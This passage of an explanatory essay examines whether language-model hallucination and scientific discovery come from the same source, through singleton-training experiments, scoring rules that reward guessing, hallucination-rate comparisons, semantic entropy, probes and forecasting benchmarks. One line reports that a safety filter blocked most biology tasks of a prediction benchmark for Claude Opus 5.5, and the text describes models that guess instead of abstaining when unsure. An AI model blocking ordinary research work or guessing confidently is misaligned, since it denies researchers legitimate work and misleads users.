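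These limits are too far apart to guarantee that more singletons will bring more discoveries. If the perfectly calibrated model's singleton share doubled to 20%, the range would be 1.2% to 8%, so its discoveries could fall from 4% to 1.2%. The theorems also require that no group of statements with similar probabilities contains both a frontier statement and one from the training data. That seems demanding, because a model might well give a good conjecture about the same probability as a fact it has seen only once.

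### Training models on more singletons

We therefore need experiments to find out whether singletons lead to discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two fairly small open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on one task in materials science and one in genetics. They varied the share of singletons from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the number of examples the same.

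The materials came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals and their calculated properties. Each prompt listed a material's elements, some of its properties and the positions of its atoms, without showing which element each atom was, and the model had to give the exact formula. A singleton was a set of elements (a chemical system) that appeared only once in the training data. The models trained first on 10,000 examples with direct answers, then on 4,000 examples with written reasoning from Claude Opus 5, which had access to the correct answers. The test used formulas that were in the September 2025 version of the database but not in the November 2024 version. The models' original training data ended in June and August 2024.

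In the genetics task, the prompt gave a 200-base DNA sequence and a change in its regulatory activity (how strongly it turns a gene on) in three human cell lines. The model had to find the single edit that caused the change. The measurements came from Gosai, Castro and colleagues' *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* (2024), which appeared after both models' training data ended. A sequence counted as a singleton if no other training sequence overlapped it by more than 150 bases.

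A higher share of singletons led to more exact matches in both tasks and for both models. For gpt-oss-20b on the materials task, the table gives the percentage of test materials that the model got right at least once in 16 attempts.

| Prompt | No singletons | Half singletons | All singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With atom positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without atom positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

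The rise of 6.5 percentage points in the first row has a standard error of 1.1, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But it is small next to the 21.3% that the model reached with no singletons. Only 1.2 points of the rise, about one standard error, came between no singletons and half singletons, and the rest came above half.

Allowing 16 attempts makes the model look more reliable than a user would find it. When the prompt contained only the elements, the version trained entirely on singletons found 13.9% of the recorded formulas but suggested an average of 13.7 different formulas for each material, so about one suggestion in a hundred matched the record.

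The difficulty also varies greatly between materials. One training example has three elements and eight atoms, which allows 21 possible formulas, while another has five elements and 36 atoms, which allows 52,360.

According to the theory, a larger share of singletons should increase both hallucination and discovery, because both come from the model's new statements. Both rose on materials that Uzunoglu and colleagues had held back from the November 2024 version of the database. On the 2025 materials, though, discoveries rose while hallucinations fell. There, 98–99% of the output was new whatever the share of singletons, so the model could hardly produce more new formulas.

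Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the materials. The mix of elements in the 2025 materials differed from the mix in the training data about 13 times as much as that of the held-back materials did. That may explain why nearly all the output was new, but not why more of it was right. Their estimate of leakage stayed about the same, so g must have risen. Singletons seem to have made the model better at choosing among candidates, which the theory doesn't predict.

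### What the singletons contribute

Matches became more common as the share of singletons rose, even when the number of chemical systems in the training set stayed the same. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on sets that all had 10,000 examples from 5,000 systems, with singleton shares from 0 to 0.4. Without this control, variety could explain the effect, because 10,000 singletons cover 10,000 systems, whereas a set of the same size with no singletons covers at most 5,000. Training on more systems should help, since about 72% of the test materials belonged to systems that were absent from training.

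This control doesn't isolate singletons completely. With no singletons, each of the 5,000 systems has two examples. With a share of 0.4, 4,000 systems have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. The second set therefore also has more systems with many examples, which could teach a model how formulas vary when the elements stay the same.

The experiments also don't match the theorems, which concern how often each statement appears. The materials experiment counted how often each chemical system appears, and different materials, such as water and hydrogen peroxide, can belong to the same system. A training set in which every system appears more than once could still consist entirely of materials that appear once each, so the Good–Turing estimate for materials would be 100%. The results are useful evidence about how to choose training data, but they don't directly test the ceiling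 or the floor.

The advantage of singletons disappeared when the models were trained on the second-stage examples three or five times instead of once. Repetition improved the results at low singleton shares and worsened them at high ones, where it also increased calibration error the most. This fits the formula for the floor, in which miscalibration offsets the singleton share. But repetition also encourages memorisation, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

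The result is relevant to whether repetition makes a model worse at learning rules, which *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* left open. In the materials task, the effect of repetition on new cases depended on the data, though those models were trained repeatedly on the whole second-stage set rather than a small part of it.

Letting the model reason for longer produced more matches at every singleton share, and matches still tended to rise with that share. Singletons from one field helped in another only when the model also trained on the second field. When Uzunoglu and colleagues mixed 4,000 genetics examples with 4,000 materials examples, results on materials generally improved as more of the genetics examples were singletons. Models trained only on genetics did much worse on materials, and the share of singletons in their training examples made no difference.

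### Whether a match is a discovery

These experiments count an output as a discovery if it exactly matches a recorded answer that the model couldn't have seen. However, some of the recorded answers may not have been new. According to the Materials Project's *Database Versions*, most of the materials added between the two versions came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project, with 15,483 added in December 2024 and about 30,000 in April 2025. But *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) had already described GNoME's results more than six months before either model's training data ended. Another 1,073 additions were recalculated ytterbium compounds. The Materials Project had withdrawn all its ytterbium compounds in 2023 because their calculated energies were wrong.

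Many of the test formulas were therefore probably public before the models' training data ended, although the models may not have learned them. Before the extra training, both models gave the test materials lower probabilities than the training materials, which counts against memorisation. Any memorised formulas would also have helped at every singleton share, so they don't easily explain the upward trend.

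Requiring an exact match also excludes valid answers. If a model proposes a stable material with the right elements and properties, but the recorded answer has a different formula, the proposal counts as a hallucination. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their test may miss such alternatives. The measured hallucination rate is therefore too high by an unknown amount, and the exchange rate is too low. The problem may be worse in genetics. A sequence of 200 bases allows 600 single-base substitutions, and several might produce the same three changes in activity, within measurement error.

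However, a match with the database doesn't show that a material can be made, because the database includes hypothetical materials that calculations predict to be unstable. One training example, CeMg₆B, has an energy about 0.37 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable combination of competing materials, so it would tend to break down into them and may be impossible to make.

Researchers can also judge generated crystals without a recorded answer. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), a review, describes a common test of whether the materials are stable, varied and absent from the training data. To assess stability, researchers usually compare a material's calculated energy with the energies of known competitors. A valid material can therefore pass even if no database lists it. But if the list of competitors is incomplete, an unstable material can look stable. For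 instance, at least 5,000 materials that earlier databases had listed as stable no longer counted as stable once GNoME's results were included. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a benchmark for crystal generators, found that using only the Materials Project for comparison can substantially overstate both stability and novelty.

### Adding an outside check

The exchange rate would be more useful if researchers could calculate it in advance, but Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that α and β are hard to estimate. Their estimate of leakage is also rough, because they treated a wrong formula as arbitrary if it appeared only once in 16 attempts. This misclassifies sensible formulas that the model rarely produces and poor ones that it repeats.

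Testing a sample of candidates gives a more direct estimate of g. In GNoME, Merchant and colleagues generated candidates, mostly by altering known crystals, and used neural networks to select those that seemed stable. They then calculated the selected candidates' energies with density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method, and trained the networks on the results. Over six rounds, the share of tested candidates that proved stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80% when the networks were given the crystal structure, and from less than 3% to 33% when they were given only the formula. If these shares are values of g, the exchange rate with the crystal structure improved from about one discovery for every 16 errors to four for every error.

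This improvement is consistent with the limit on the exchange rate, because that limit applies to a fixed set of training data. Each round of calculations added new data, including candidates that had failed, and so changed which of the remaining candidates were likely to be stable.

A check can also remove errors before they reach a user. In the example where 10% of the output is unseen, a perfect check would discard all the false new statements and keep the 1.2% that were discoveries, whatever the exchange rate. Das and Srivastava similarly suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while the model still produces new statements. The exchange rate therefore limits a model's accuracy only when the model works without outside checks.

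When a checker is available, the exchange rate determines how many tests each discovery takes. If all the candidates are on the frontier, the average is 1/g, or five tests when g is 0.2. In the same example, leakage into the arbitrary band raises the average to about eight. If a test costs t and a discovery is worth v, a candidate is worth testing when its chance of being true exceeds t/v. A 1% chance may justify a cheap calculation but not a clinical trial.

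The quick calculation may not settle the question, though. GNoME added 381,000 entries to the list of materials calculated to be stable. When Merchant and colleagues published their results, they could match only 736 of GNoME's structures to crystals that other researchers had made independently.

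## What a model's confidence reveals about its errors

A model's own confidence sometimes shows which of its outputs need checking, which is useful because outside checks take time and money. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement was enough to show that it was guessing. But it answered all three times, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew.

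### Why models answer when they are unsure

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. A random guess at a birthday, for example, scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that always answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and one that guesses. The model that guesses scores higher, so developers who train and select models for high scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

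Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only if p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points when t is 0.9. A model that is 80% sure should answer when t is 0.75, because it would gain 0.2 points on average, but abstain when t is 0.9, because it would lose 1 point on average. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring is the case where t is zero.

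Earlier versions of the American SAT exam also took off points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the confidence threshold in each question, because otherwise which model is best depends on an unstated penalty. Examiners could then raise the threshold and see whether a model abstains more often, without asking it to report its confidence as a number. Reported confidence can also mislead. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, includes a measure of calibration error, but a model that got every question wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

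Kalai and colleagues found in mid-2025 that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix software bugs, a wrong fix scores the same as admitting failure. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so it may also reward guessing. Letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive, since a guess still has a better chance of scoring than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing. The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of models' guessing it causes.

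Some leaderboards have changed since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, revised its main index so that accuracy on a test of factual knowledge counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination on the same test counts for 5%. The firm also uses a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets models decline to answer.

Even a weight of 5% may be enough to discourage guessing on that test, because the firm calculates the hallucination rate only over questions the model didn't get right. Suppose a model fails to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. Replacing one abstention with a right answer gains it 10/1,000 of a point on the index, while a wrong answer loses it about 5/400. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model is more than about 56% sure. Most of the index comes from other tests, though, where this penalty doesn't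 apply.

### How often current models guess

The firm's test of factual knowledge covers business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Artificial Analysis publishes rates that show roughly how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

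A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the missing figures can be calculated from the published ones. The last two columns of the table show the same results rescored with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. All the figures are approximate.

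| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score if t = 0.75 | Score if t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right but also has the highest hallucination rate in the table. Three of the models nearly tie when a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the most cautious of them scores highest when it loses 9. The less cautious models might do better if the instructions stated the penalty, since they could then abstain more often. A cautious model doesn't necessarily answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 8%.

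Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later that day. The model's rate on the Artificial Analysis test was about 50%. Revising a test's questions can also change the rate. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the version of that test used in September and 4% on the version introduced in October, which dropped questions that had become too easy and corrected or clarified others.

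### Whether the training data fix the rate

These differences seem inconsistent with the view that the statistics of the training data determine how often a model hallucinates. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra. The two Gemini models are 7 points apart.

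OpenAI may have changed its training data between models, so these comparisons don't isolate the cause. A better comparison uses one model at two settings. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% when reasoning at high effort before answering, but 4% at medium effort. The training data were presumably the same in both cases, so something else must have changed the rate.

All of this is consistent with the bound for rare facts, which applies to calibrated models that give answers about as often as answers appear in their training data. The data still limit which arbitrary facts a model can get right without looking them up. How it handles the remaining questions depends on its later training and settings, both of which developers can change.

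Abstaining more often may lower a model's accuracy, because some of the guesses it withholds would have been right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon was 5 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier and less capable Google model, and abstention may explain the drop. The loss would be small if a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and researchers have tried several ways of measuring how well it does.

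### Token probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. However, this is the probability of one particular wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but they split the probability between them, and longer wordings usually get less of it.

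One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to show it the answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability the model gives to the word "true". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models judged their own answers reasonably well this way, and did better when they could also see several of their other attempts.

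Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared repeated answers by their meaning. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness that its answers can differ.
2. Use a second language model to check whether each pair of answers implies each other, and group the answers that do.
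3. Calculate the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups.

If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose a model gives ten answers about somebody's birthday. Four mean 3 July, three mean 15 June, two mean 1 January and one means 30 September. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.28. The highest possible value for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30. Now suppose the model names the capital of France ten times, using one wording five times, another three times and a third twice. If we treat each wording as a different answer, the entropy is about 1.03, and the model seems almost as uncertain about the capital as about the birthday. Grouping the answers by meaning reduces the entropy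 to zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer was rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal would score 50%. Semantic entropy averaged 79%, and entropy without grouping averaged 69%. Semantic entropy is clearly better, but it still ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order, and it takes extra computation to generate the repeated answers and compare them.

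Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also expose invented citations. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) had models cite works, then asked them several times who wrote each one. The models often named the right authors for real works, but their answers for invented works tended to vary.

### Signals inside the model

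Another approach looks at a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Researchers collect questions whose answers they know, record the activations while the model answers, and label each answer right or wrong. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If h is the list of activations at some point in the answer, a simple probe estimates the probability of an error as

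P(error) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Once trained, it needs only one answer, so it costs much less to run than semantic entropy.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network as the probe. It classified statements as true or false with 71–83% accuracy, depending on the model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, their probe ranked 90% of pairs correctly by the measure described above, compared with 71% for semantic entropy.

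Probes aren't general detectors of falsehood, though. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) found that a probe trained on one kind of question often failed on others. A probe learns whatever distinguished right from wrong answers in its training examples, which someone had to label. Nobody can yet label untested predictions, so a researcher has to hope that a probe trained on settled questions also works on open ones.

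*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers traced how the model's features, patterns of activation that often correspond to recognisable concepts, affected each other. They found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress this group and let the model respond.

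When researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, and it said basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had invented, the default stayed on and the model declined. They then artificially activated the features for familiar names while asking about Batkin, and the model claimed that he played chess. This is good evidence that the features affect whether the model answers, although the study covered few prompts and a model that is now old.

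A model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether it has learned a particular fact about that person. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall one of his papers.

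The opposite mistake seems possible too. A model with the same mechanism, trained on the chemistry of 1870, might decline a question about "eka-aluminium" because it didn't recognise the name, which Mendeleev had not yet introduced. It might decline even if it could have worked out a good answer from the neighbouring elements.

### Errors that a model makes consistently

Repeated answers reveal an error only if the answers vary. A model may have learned from its fine-tuning data that people in Paris code in Java. If someone asks it ten times which programming language Raul, who lives in Paris, uses, it may answer Java every time, in which case the semantic entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero if it answers ten times that he speaks French. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and doesn't cover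 systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation.

This can happen even when the model isn't certain. If it gives its most likely answer a probability of 95%, the threshold Wong used for artifacts, ten independent answers will all agree about 60% of the time. At 99%, they will all agree about 90% of the time.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studies spurious correlations, a common source of such errors. These are patterns that are frequent in the training data but don't always hold, such as a link between surnames and nationalities. In controlled experiments, they led models to give false answers, often with high confidence, and common detection methods, including confidence measures and probes, missed these answers. The errors persisted in larger models. Refusal fine-tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it can't answer, didn't eliminate them either, perhaps because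 the models showed no sign of being unsure.

Some of these errors would remain even with perfect calibration. Suppose 100 people share a surname, 90 of them are Finnish, and the model has no other information about them. A calibrated model would classify each person as Finnish with 90% confidence and be wrong about ten. Because every answer has the same confidence, no confidence threshold can separate the ten wrong answers from the 90 right ones. The 90% figure is still useful because users can tell from it how often to expect an error, but identifying the wrong answers requires information about the individual people.

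Huang and colleagues' analysis suggests that a model can become overconfident in a rule it learned from only a few examples. If so, a user who sees 99% confidence can't tell whether it is based on thousands of cases or on four.

Recalling a fact and inferring one could leave different traces in a model's activations, so a probe might be able to detect which answers were inferred. But it would flag Raul's French along with his Java. Like the filter for images between clusters, it couldn't distinguish an error from a discovery. To do that, a probe would need labelled examples in which the particular link fails, and someone would first have to notice that it fails.

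Models can also be confidently wrong about things they have learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), by Adi Simhi and colleagues, examines false answers to questions that a model can otherwise answer correctly. With one Mistral model and one style of prompt, about 20% of these hallucinations had a certainty above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for calling an answer certain. Some had both high probability and low semantic entropy. Simhi and colleagues also found such errors in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, and concluded that random noise didn't explain them.

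By the same figures, about 80% of the hallucinations in that setting fell below the threshold, so filtering by confidence would still have caught most of them. The confident ones also differ from the errors about Raul, because the model had the right answer available, and rewording the question might produce it. For Raul's programming language, there is no right answer to recover, and every rewording would probably produce Java.

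The share of confident errors therefore probably depends on the kind of question. Guesses about arbitrary facts such as birthdays often vary when the question is repeated, although a model that always answered 1 January would be consistent and nearly always wrong. Errors that come from a strong pattern vary less. This makes them harder to tell from valid predictions in science, where new predictions also usually come from extending a pattern.

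### Why low confidence does not refute a novel prediction

Discarding a model's low-confidence outputs removes many errors, but it can also remove most of the valid new predictions a scientist is looking for. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 new predictions a 20% chance of being true, about 20 of them are true. A filter that keeps only predictions with at least 75% confidence would discard all 100, including the true ones.

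A low probability can also be strong evidence when there are many alternatives. If a calibrated model gave a 1% probability to one of the 52,360 possible formulas for the five-element material in Uzunoglu and colleagues' training data, that formula would very likely be wrong. But it would still be about 520 times as likely to be right as a formula picked at random, and might well be the best one to test first.

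Disagreement between attempts has the same problem. When Uzunoglu and colleagues gave their singleton-trained model only a material's elements, most of its 16 attempts differed from one another, so its semantic entropy must usually have been close to the maximum. A filter based on disagreement would have discarded nearly all its answers, including the correct ones it found for about one material in seven.

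Some questions also have more than one right answer. If a chemist asks for a stable compound of certain elements and the model proposes ten different ones, the semantic entropy is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers, even if all ten compounds are stable. Semantic entropy measures doubt only when a question has a single right answer, so the high value here may reflect variety, which the chemist would welcome.

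A model's probabilities may also reflect what people have written more than what is true. For example, a language model trained on the early reports of gallium's discovery would probably have given the discoverer's inaccurate measurement of the metal's density a high probability and Mendeleev's more accurate prediction a low one.

The penalty formula suggests a more sensible way to use low confidence, which is to set the threshold t by comparing the harm of an error with the benefit of a right answer. When a patient asks about the dose of a drug, the harm might be nine times the benefit, so the model should abstain unless it is more than 90% sure. For a chemist who can test suggestions cheaply, the threshold might be only 1%. The same model could reasonably decline to answer the patient and still give the chemist a long list of improbable compounds.

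The model's confidence is most useful to the chemist for deciding what to test first. If tests cost the same and discoveries are equally valuable, she should start with the predictions most likely to be true. This works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as they rank the candidates in roughly the right order. She needs accurate probabilities only to decide when to stop testing.

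## How well models predict experiments they have not seen

Testing the predictions a model rates most likely first helps a chemist only if those predictions come true more often than the others. Several groups have checked this using real experiments that the models are unlikely to have seen. One group found that models predicted the results much better than human experts, while another found that models were wrong about three-quarters of the time or more. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers posed the questions and measured confidence.

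### Recall and forecasting

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) distinguish backward-looking tasks, such as supplying a citation, from forward-looking tasks, such as predicting what an experiment will find. Language models mix information from many noisy sources, which makes them unreliable for exact citations. Luo and colleagues consider the same tendency a virtue in forecasting, where they regard the result as a generalisation or prediction rather than a hallucination.

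This fits the evidence that one learned pattern can produce both true and false outputs. A forecast that the experiment contradicts is as false as an invented citation. The main difference is that anyone can look up a citation today, but nobody can check a forecast until someone runs the experiment. Mixing sources is also more likely to give a true answer about an experiment's result than about a paper's title, because similar experiments are evidence about the result, while a title is closer to an arbitrary fact.

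### Choosing the real abstract

Luo and colleagues built a test called BrainBench to measure forecasting. Its main part uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract, changing the result but not the background or methods. For example, they replaced "decreases" with "increases" or swapped the roles of two brain regions. The task was to pick the real abstract from each pair.

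The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated each abstract's perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of t tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

and the abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, and the 171 human experts 63.4%. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about the topic of a question reached 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and versions trained for conversation did worse than the versions they came from.

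The models might have memorised some of the abstracts. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but that the model predicts well has probably been memorised. The BrainBench abstracts didn't show this pattern, although the Gettysburg Address did. But this check probably can't detect an abstract that appeared only once in a model's training data, because for models with known training data, articles from that data looked much the same as articles from outside it.

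Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated before publication. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that included neither preprints nor the test abstracts, and it too beat the experts. The researchers suspect that models store articles seen only once as general patterns, which help them predict results. The later singleton experiments in materials science and genetics give this idea some support.

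A harder problem is that an abstract may contain hints about the result. Scientists write the background and methods sentences after they have seen the result, and may choose what to mention accordingly. A scientist planning an experiment would have only the plan, which can't contain such hints. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences that contained the altered result, accuracy fell sharply. So the models were using the rest of the abstract, but the test doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from knowledge of neuroscience and how much from hints in the framing.

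Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the size of the difference between its two perplexities. Every model was right more often when it was more confident, as were the human experts. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, although a difference in perplexity isn't a probability. The result is still enough for choosing what to test first.

A model can do well on BrainBench without reading as humans do. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small models on 20 years of neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order. These models did about as well as models trained on the normal text, and the largest, with 774 million parameters, beat the human experts. The neuroscience literature apparently contains regularities that even a small model can learn in either direction.

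### Answering without a pair to choose from

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025, when the training data of the 15 models tested had already been collected. Only 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, while 32% require a written answer and 28% require a number within an acceptable range. The models couldn't search the web.

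The models answered 14–26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. Three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and each answered questions from their own subfield. If each multiple-choice question has one right option out of three or four, someone who guessed on those and got every other question wrong would score about 10–13% overall. The weakest models did little better than that.

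Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models and experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to predict to about 80% on those they considered very feasible. The experts averaged about 20% overall, so they can have rated at most about a fifth of the questions very feasible.

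For planning experiments, this difference matters more than the similar overall accuracy. An expert who is right 20% of the time is still useful on the questions they can identify as predictable, but if a model has the same accuracy and its ratings are uninformative, researchers can't tell which of its answers to use.

The models were more accurate on questions that experts rated as more predictable, but the models' own ratings didn't identify those questions. A laboratory might therefore do better to have an expert rate how predictable a question is than to have the model rate its own answer.

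The models also made poor use of what they had learned. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models relevant background facts chosen by experts, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Every model could already answer questions about more than 70% of those facts, but including even the familiar ones generally helped. When the models wrote their own background notes instead, their accuracy usually fell.

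### Ranking experiments with tools and time

The *SciPredict* models are now old, and they had no tools. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that could search the web, write code and run simulations for up to eight hours. Each task described a set of experiments, such as one chemical reaction with 13 different additives, and the agent had to rank them by a measured outcome, such as the yield. The benchmark has 100 public tasks based on papers published since January 2025, and 16 private tasks based on unpublished experiments.

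Tu and colleagues scored each ranking by its Spearman correlation with the measurements. For n experiments without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. If an agent ranks four experiments correctly except for swapping the top two, it scores 0.8.

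On the public tasks, average scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, but its average covers only 44 tasks, most of them in materials science, because a safety filter blocked most of the others as a biological risk. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.431 on all 100. The median score of a single run was 0.40, which corresponds to putting about 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

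Tu and colleagues chose the public tasks partly for difficulty, so these averages don't measure how predictable experiments are in general. They left out comparisons in which the outcome simply rose or fell with one condition, and judged difficulty mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in trial runs. They selected the private tasks without using model scores, and on those tasks 12 of the 13 combinations of model and settings ranked the experiments significantly better than chance. This is good evidence of real prediction, because the agents could neither remember the results nor look them up.

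The private tasks are too few to give a precise average, and their scores varied greatly. In one series of experiments on solutions of a lithium salt in various solvents, all 13 combinations ranked the solutions' conductivity almost perfectly, with scores from 0.89 to 0.95. Scores were much lower for the voltage range over which solutions from the same series stay stable, from −0.55 to 0.07. The average was −0.35, so reversing the rankings would usually have improved them.

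More computation didn't detectably help. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long on its highest reasoning setting as on medium, and it scored 0.409, compared with 0.431 on medium. The difference could be chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.03 with 95% confidence. Across all the models, revising a first complete ranking raised the score about as often as it lowered it.

The agents often calculated quantities that didn't determine the result, and a longer simulation can make such a value more precise without improving the prediction. One task was to rank eight light-emitting molecules by the share of absorbed light that they re-emit. Runs in which the agent considered how the molecules lose energy without emitting light scored 0.55 to 0.88. Runs in which it mainly considered how strongly the molecules emit light scored −0.50 to 0.17, despite also involving hours of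 quantum-chemical calculation.

### Errors that models share

On average, rankings from different agents had a correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. If their errors were unrelated, two rankings that each correlate at 0.33 with the measurements should correlate with each other at only about 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.11. Most of the agreement therefore came from shared assumptions rather than from accuracy.

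Tu and colleagues identified one of these assumptions, that an outcome will rise or fall steadily with a numerical condition such as temperature. When experiments differed in such a condition, about a quarter of the agents' rankings followed a steady trend, compared with 11% of the measured results. The gap is partly due to the choice of tasks, which excluded simple trends, but a steady trend can also be wrong in real research.

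In one task, the agents had to rank six copper–gold electrodes by how much of one hydrogen isotope ended up in a reaction's product. The measured order was almost unrelated to the share of gold. Seven of the 13 model combinations ranked the electrodes by share of gold in the same direction, four submitted the exact reverse, and all 11 scored close to zero. GLM-5.3 calculated reaction energies on each surface, submitted an order that didn't steadily rise or fall with the share of gold, and scored 0.54.

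Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in BrainBench. Question difficulty correlated at 0.75 between different models, but at only 0.15 between models and human experts. They see this as a reason to combine models with people, because a person is more likely than a second model to get different questions wrong.

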